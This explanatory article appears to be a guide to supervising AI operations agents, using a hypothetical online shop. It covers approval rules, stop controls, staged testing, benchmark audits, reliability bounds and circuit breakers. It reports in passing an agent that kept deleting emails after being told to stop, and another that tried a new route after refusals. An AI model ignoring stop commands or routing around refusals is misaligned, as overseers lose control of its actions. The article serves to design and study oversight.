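| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

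Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging the information may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The last screen stated what the action would do and linked each claim to a recorded event, but gave no verdict.

The shop can apply this by showing the engineer the error rates, the dependency map and fraud-check's connection count before the agent's proposal. The request should also say whether the action is reversible, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. None of these studies tested whether seeing the evidence first protects an engineer from a wrong diagnosis, and it can't help if the agent never collected the relevant evidence.

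If two engineers review each request and each independently catches 45% of bad ones, together they catch about 70%. For the failover, the second engineer would save another $6,200, which justifies the additional wait at a cost of $1,000. For an action that could lose $40,000, the second engineer would save only about $500, which doesn't justify that wait. The engineers should decide separately, since the second may otherwise defer to the first. They will still miss some of the same bad requests, as models do, especially if both read only the agent's report.

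### Stopping an action that has started

People need a way to interrupt an agent's actions as well as approve them beforehand. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A typed "stop" is only more text for the model to interpret. Refusing requests doesn't end a run either, as an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* found when the agent tried another approach. The shop's stop control should be a switch in the orchestration layer that blocks new tool calls, cancels queued ones and revokes the agent's credentials, whatever the model does next.

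Stopping an action halfway can be dangerous. If a failover stops after the old main database goes offline but before the standby takes over, the shop has no working database. Ievlev and colleagues provide a graceful stop, which finishes the current step, and an immediate stop, which loses the measurement in progress. The shop could use a graceful stop between copies of payments and an immediate one for read queries. For the failover, the tool itself has to finish or reverse the switch.

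A stop control works only if somebody can react in time. It would not have saved PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds.

### Autonomy granted and withdrawn in a laboratory

*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measures tiny electronic devices at very low temperatures. In one mode, the agent writes the code for each measurement and a person runs it. In the other, the agent runs the code itself.

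The operator grants autonomous mode for one session at a time. They first run a safety program that sets limits on the instruments, then type a phrase given in the instructions. The agent then goes through a checklist of equipment conditions, such as the magnet being at zero field, and autonomous mode begins only if every item passes.

Within the session, a setting outside the limits raises an error before any hardware moves. The instructions also list which operations need consent and which are banned. The agent can add to the measurement record but can't edit or delete what is already there. Some of these limits depend on the agent's cooperation, because it can run other commands on the control computer without asking.

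The operator can interrupt a measurement or withdraw the agent's permission to act autonomously at any time. If the agent identifies a possible danger to the equipment, it must stop, notify the operator and return to supervised mode. It did this during a test on one device, when a leakage current rose unexpectedly fast at voltages still within the limits. The agent then waited 11.4 hours overnight until the operator judged the leakage acceptable and granted autonomy again.

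The duty to stop added protection, because fixed limits alone would have let that measurement continue. The requests were also rare. The operator had to intervene only twice across six sessions on two devices before the agent reached its conclusion. But a cold device can wait overnight with little harm, whereas the shop would lose about 4,100 sales in 11.4 hours at its evening rate, so the shop's approval requests need a deadline, after which the software pages a second engineer.

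### When waiting is the greater danger

In some work, pausing for review would spoil the result. Ievlev and colleagues give the example of an experiment that tracks how atoms spread as a sample heats up. The intervals between measurements matter, so the review has to wait until the whole series is finished.

A similar case arises in security work. Suppose the shop's agent sees a staff account downloading thousands of customer records. Disabling the account is easy to undo, and a mistake would lock out a colleague for a while, costing perhaps $500. Even if the agent were wrong one time in five, asking first would save only $80, and a thief could copy the records in the ten minutes before the engineer replied. An agent with a poor error rate can therefore act alone when waiting for approval could do much more harm than a mistake. For less urgent actions that are easy to undo, the agent could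 announce what it plans to do and proceed unless somebody objects within two minutes.

The same reasoning can give a different answer for the failover. If the main database stops completely, all 100 checkouts a minute fail, and a ten-minute wait for approval costs about $15,000. Asking is still worthwhile if the engineer catches 80% of mistakes, because that saves $20,000. It isn't worthwhile if the engineer catches only 45%, which saves $11,250, or is asleep and takes half an hour to respond.

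That is a reason to avoid a slow approval, but not a reason to let a language model decide. The shop can write a fixed procedure that fails over only if three separate monitors can't reach the main database and the standby has every recent order. If those conditions cut the chance of a wrong failover to 0.5%, asking for approval would save at most $2,500, and the procedure should run immediately. An engineer would approve the conditions before any outage, and a persuasive but wrong diagnosis could not trigger the procedure.

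## Testing an agent before giving it more authority

The approval rule depends on how often the agent's requests are wrong, but a new agent has no record of requests. The online shop can build that record in stages, starting where a mistake does no harm. Few teams have let an agent make changes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 systems that use language models in operations. Fourteen only advised people, six investigated with read-only access, and two could change the system they worked on. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in a live system.

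### Five stages

| Stage | What happens at the shop | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent investigates past alerts from stored data | Whether it finds causes that engineers have already confirmed | Whether a repair would work |
| Injected faults | Engineers break a test copy of the shop on purpose | Whether a repair works, and what happens if a tool fails halfway | How the agent handles faults that nobody thought to inject |
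| Silent running | The agent investigates live alerts, and the engineer can't see its reports | How it copes with current data, slow tools and missing logs | Whether its reports would help the engineer |
| Advice | The engineer sees the reports and does the work | Whether people use the advice and notice its mistakes | What the agent would do without a person checking |
| Limited action | The agent makes one small kind of change | Actual recoveries and actual damage | Rare accidents, and the effects of larger changes |

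Zhao and colleagues grade evidence in a similar way. In their scheme, a deployment shows that people use a system but not that it improves anything. To measure an improvement, the shop could randomly choose which alerts come with the agent's advice, then compare recovery times. Each grade also applies only to the part that the team tested, so a good record of diagnosis is not evidence that the agent picks the right version to roll back to.

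Injected faults can be too easy to diagnose. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined public test collections and found that in most cases the faulty service had the most prominent symptoms. An agent that always blamed the service with the most prominent symptoms would do well on those tests, but at the shop it would wrongly blame checkout. The shop's tests should include faults that cause worse symptoms in other services than in the faulty one.

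Silent running, often called shadow mode, exposes problems outside the model itself. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, lists missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations and unnoticed corrections by employees. For a fair comparison, the engineer should record the true cause before reading the agent's report.

### Keeping hindsight out of a replay

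People write incident records after they know the cause, so a careless replay reveals the cause to the agent. The shop's record of the fraud-check fault might be titled "Connection limit too low", which would reveal what to look for. In the replay, the agent should receive only the alert that fired at 20:05.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test faults, applies this rule by describing the symptom but not the faulty component or the mechanism. OpenRCA, an older collection, is less strict because its questions always include the number of root causes, which no live alert does (*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, 2026).

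The tools need a simulated clock too. If the engineer rolled back fraud-check at 20:25, a query for recent deployments at 20:06 must not return that rollback. The dependency map, the runbooks and any stored lessons should also be the versions from that evening, because the runbook branch the engineer added the next morning checks for this fault. Huang and colleagues tested their learning agents on the most recent cases so that no lesson came from a later incident.

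The choice of test incidents can also make the agent look better than it is, since archives mostly hold failures that somebody explained. The shop should add alerts that cleared by themselves and periods when nothing was wrong to the test set. *Causely* (2026), a study of a commercial diagnosis product, reports that agents without the product used 1.4 to 7.2 times as much time and as many tokens on a healthy system as on a faulty one, because they kept searching until they could present a pattern as an incident. The study promotes the product, but any team can repeat the test cheaply. An agent that reports faults in a healthy system should not have a rollback tool.

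### Right answers without the evidence

Cloud-OpsBench contains 754 faults of 57 types in two test systems. Wang and colleagues injected each fault into a running system, confirmed that it had taken effect, and recorded the output of 12 diagnostic tools. Agents choose their own queries but all investigate the same recorded failure, whereas in a live test the same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next. For each fault, annotators listed the facts an investigation has to establish and allowed several ways to establish each one.

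GPT-5 named the right component and the right type of fault in 68% of cases on both systems, but it often did so without collecting the evidence needed to confirm its answer. This happened in 33.1% of all cases on one system and 29.4% on the other, or about 49% and 43% of its correct diagnoses. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may investigate more thoroughly.

To check whether the annotators had overlooked valid evidence, Wang and colleagues read 100 such runs from three models. Only five contained valid evidence that the annotators had missed. In 73, the agent stopped at a log message or event that described the symptom, and in 22, it guessed while other causes were still possible. One agent without sufficient evidence correctly blamed a wrong port number in a service's settings. It had confirmed that the configured address refused connections but had never looked up which port the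 database was using.

The shop's agent would make this mistake if it blamed fraud-check's connection limit as soon as it read "timed out waiting for a database connection". That diagnosis would be right tonight, but on another night the same message could come from a program that never releases its connections. Restoring the old limit would then only delay the next failure. A test gives a lucky diagnosis the same mark as a sound one, even though the lucky one is less likely to lead to the right repair.

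*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 500 injected faults. The researchers knew where each fault began, so they could trace its effects forward and record the path to the symptom. On average across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. They found the exact set of root causes in 20.7%.

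Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In 21.7% of cases on one of the Cloud-OpsBench systems, the small model Qwen3-14B collected all the evidence it needed but still gave the wrong diagnosis. The shop should therefore grade the answer and the evidence separately. Code can check the trace for a query about fraud-check's own connection count, and a run passes only if the trace contains that query and the agent names the right change.

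### How much of an improvement survives an audit

A score can also rise because the developers fitted the agent to the test. In *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, Kuvshinova and Jin (2026) audited their own agent for this. They looked for hints in the prompt that matched the benchmark's scenarios, and for a fallback rule that names a cause when the agent hasn't reached a verdict. They also made sure the same model judged every version, since a more lenient judge could make a new version look better.

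On 19 recorded incidents, they compared an earlier version of the agent with the new one, then removed the scenario-specific hints from the new version's prompt:

| Score, from 0 to 1 | Earlier version | New version | New version without the hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the root cause (F1) | 0.684 | 0.947 | 0.696 |
| Locating the first affected service | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.368 |
| Tracing how the failure spread | 0.409 | 0.450 | 0.288 |

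The new version scored 26.3 points higher than the earlier version at naming the root cause, but only 1.2 points higher when its hints were removed. Without hints, it did worse than the earlier version on the other two measures. The earlier version kept its own hints in this comparison, so the redesign may have contributed more than 1.2 points.

Even the remaining gain came mainly from incidents where the fault-injection object was visible in the data and counted as the correct answer. A real outage has no such object. Kuvshinova and Jin had not finished checking how many answers came from the fallback rule, and they ran each incident only once. They also tried five incidents on a live test system but declined to report a success rate, because old alerts carried over between trials and request records were sometimes missing. In one trial, the connection to those records failed without an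 error message, and the system identified the wrong service as the cause.

At the shop, a script that injects faults might appear in the list of recent deployments as "fault-test", which could reveal the test to the agent. The team should give the script an ordinary name, remove hints about known test cases, and count a run without a verdict as a failure. Where possible, code should mark the results. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth have an agent repair a faulty program. Code, rather than a model, then judges the repair by repeating the failing operation. Three of the six models they tested repaired all five incidents.

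### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on one run may fail on the next. If it has a chance *p* of handling a particular incident correctly, and *k* runs are independent, then

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k;
- the chance that every run succeeds is *p*ᵏ, which they call pass^k.

If an agent's chance of success on each run is *p* = 0.8, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 99.97%, but the chance of five successes is 33%. The first measure suits work where a test can pick out the good attempt. The second is the better measure for an agent that rolls back live services, because a correct rollback on the second try doesn't undo the damage from the first.

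*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5% of runs, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times. Many failed runs ended normally after a valid change to the records, so the agent's own report was a poor guide to whether the work was right.

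If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, the chance of 20 successes in a row would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. The actual figure was far higher because the agent nearly always succeeded on some tasks and usually failed on others. An operations team can therefore repeat each test incident to find the kinds of alert that the agent handles every time, and extend the agent's authority only for those.

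Averages can hide these differences. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, two models each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but one completed 51% of the tasks in all three attempts and the other only 43%.

### What a clean record proves

The rough rule of dividing three by the number of trials is too pessimistic for a short record, which needs an exact calculation. Suppose the agent has made *n* rollback requests and none was wrong. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

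*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The models that repaired all five incidents for C and Yashwanth could therefore fail almost half the time on similar ones. Malik's thresholds of 10 and 50 successful runs correspond to upper bounds of 26% and 5.8% on the failure rate. If one case fails, a bound of 1% requires about 470 cases instead of 300.

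The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them. A record from quiet weekday evenings may not hold on the busiest shopping day of the year, and it does not cover deliberate attacks.

Repeated runs of the same incident don't count as new cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why. If a team runs *M* different incidents *N* times each, the variance of the average success rate is

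(*b* + *w*/*N*) / *M*,

where *b* measures how much the true success rate differs between incidents and *w* how much results vary between runs of the same incident. More runs reduce only the second part. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, while treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5.

If the shop's agent succeeds in all ten runs of 30 different incidents, it has 300 successes. The upper bound on its failure rate for a new incident should be based on the 30 incidents, so it is 9.5% instead of 1%.

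### Why a change reopens the question

An agent's record applies only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that was tested. A newer model can be worse at a particular job, even if it comes from the same company. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of runs and the later GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%.

An upgrade that improves a model's average performance can still make it worse at individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on the same 507 tasks. Its average improved in all five business areas, but its success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126. Some of the declines were probably due to chance, but a team whose most common alert was among the tasks that really got worse would have been better off with the old model.

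The effects of changing the prompt are just as unpredictable. When Wang and colleagues gave agents written guidance based on earlier successful investigations, accuracy on one test system rose from 76% to 82% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell from 70% to 63% with Qwen3.5-27B. The software around the model also affects performance. On the harder system, a plain agent loop using GLM-5.1 collected complete evidence in 38% of cases, while the coding agent Codex, using the same model, did so in 81%.

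A small change to a tool can remove the clue an agent needs to diagnose a fault. In one of Kuvshinova and Jin's live trials, a tool cut off its output just before the setting that had caused the fault. If a new version of the shop's deployment tool listed only the last five changes, the agent might never see that fraud-check's connection limit had been lowered.

After each change, the shop can rerun the stored replays and injected faults overnight, then put the agent back into silent running or approval for a while, rather than repeat every stage. The old record is still useful for comparison, but its clean cases no longer count towards the bound. Some model providers update a model without changing its name, so the shop should request a fixed version if the provider offers one.

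### A promotion record for one rollback

The shop is now considering letting the agent roll back one copy of a service without waiting for the engineer. It should first decide how much error it can accept. A mistaken rollback of one copy could cost up to $9,200 in lost checkouts and double charges. By the approval rule, with a catch rate of 80% and a $1,000 cost of waiting, letting the agent act alone is worthwhile if fewer than 13.6% of its rollbacks are wrong. A clean record of 21 requests would support an error rate below that limit.

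When one action covers all ten copies, the possible loss is ten times as large. The acceptable error rate falls to 1.4%, and the shop would need to see about 220 requests without an error. Limiting the damage each action can do also shortens the test.

The agent has already requested one wrong rollback, when it blamed version 88 of payments. If the shop counts that request, the agent needs 33 requests in total with no other mistake. If the shop changes the prompt to prevent a repeat, it can start a new record but must keep the old one on file. An agent that is wrong 13.6% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 21 requests without a mistake. If the shop allowed it up to ten attempts, with small changes between them, such an agent would have a 38% chance of passing at least once.

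After the shop has changed the prompt and run the tests again, the record might contain the following:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Roll back one copy of a service to the version that ran just before |
| Situation | A checkout alert within 60 minutes of a release |
| Change in authority | From waiting for approval to acting alone; the other nine copies still need approval |
| Configuration | The versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy rule |
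| Replay | 40 past alerts, five runs each: no wrong rollback, and the right cause with complete evidence every time for 29 alerts |
| Injected faults | 30 faults, including ten where the latest release was sound: no wrong rollback |
| Silent running | 15 live alerts: the log tool failed twice, and the agent reported it both times |
| Requests on live alerts | 24 requests on different alerts, none wrong when an engineer reviewed them the next day: upper bound 11.7% |
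| Not tested | Two faults at once; traffic on the busiest shopping days |
| Expiry | In six months, or when anything in the configuration changes |

The agent's failure to solve 11 of the past alerts consistently doesn't prevent its promotion, because an agent that can't find the cause hands the alert over to the engineer, whereas a wrong rollback does damage. The shop should write down what counts as wrong before the test begins, or it may be tempted to excuse a borderline case later.

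The bound uses only the 24 live requests. Adding the replays and injected faults would make the bound look better, but the team chose those cases, and they may be easier than the alerts that arrive on their own.

### When to withdraw the authority

A promotion record can turn out to be wrong or go out of date, so the shop needs a circuit breaker that makes the agent get approval again before acting. Malik describes breakers for single categories of incident and one for the whole system, which can return every agent to giving advice if failures rise across all categories. Malik gives no figures for the thresholds that would trip either kind of breaker.

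Suppose the shop looks at the agent's last 20 rollbacks. It would be content with an agent that is wrong 3% of the time and wants to stop one that has deteriorated to 20%:

| Wrong rollbacks that trip the breaker | Chance that the good agent trips it within 20 rollbacks | Chance that the bad agent trips it within 20 rollbacks | Average number of rollbacks before the bad agent trips it |
|---|---|---|---|
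| 1 | 46% | 99% | 5 |
| 2 | 12% | 93% | 10 |
| 3 | 2% | 79% | 15 |

A breaker that trips after one mistake would stop the good agent almost half the time. If ten rollbacks came up during the review that followed, the engineer would have to approve each one, and the waiting would cost about $10,000. A threshold of three would rarely stop the good agent, but it allows three wrong rollbacks, which could cost up to $27,600. A threshold of two is a reasonable choice here. No breaker can protect against an action that could lose the database, because even one mistake is too many and a breaker trips only after the damage.

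Some events should trip the breaker immediately, whatever the count. Examples are a rollback that code could not reverse, a double charge, or any attempt to use a credential the shop did not give the agent. The breaker should also trip if it stops receiving measurements, since it can't count mistakes without them.

The sooner the shop learns of a mistake, the sooner the breaker can react. Code can count a rollback as wrong within minutes if the changed copy does no better than the other nine. But if the agent removes a sound release and the errors happen to stop at the same time, the mistake may not come to light until the next day's review. Malik also tracks how often engineers override the agent, which can give an earlier warning, though an engineer may override a sound decision out of habit.

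The breaker for the whole shop should detect a few mistakes in several categories at once. One wrong rollback of payments, one needless restart of checkout and one false report about fraud-check would not trip the breaker for any one category. Together they could point to a shared cause, such as faulty metrics or an unannounced change to the model.

When a breaker trips, code should withdraw the agent's authority to act alone but let it keep its read tools so it can still investigate. A person then decides whether to restore that authority. If both wrong rollbacks followed a fault in the metrics tool, the shop can repair the tool, rerun the stored tests and require approval for the agent's actions again until it has a new track record. If the agent misread good evidence, the 24 clean requests were probably luck, and the team should look for the same misreading in its earlier traces.
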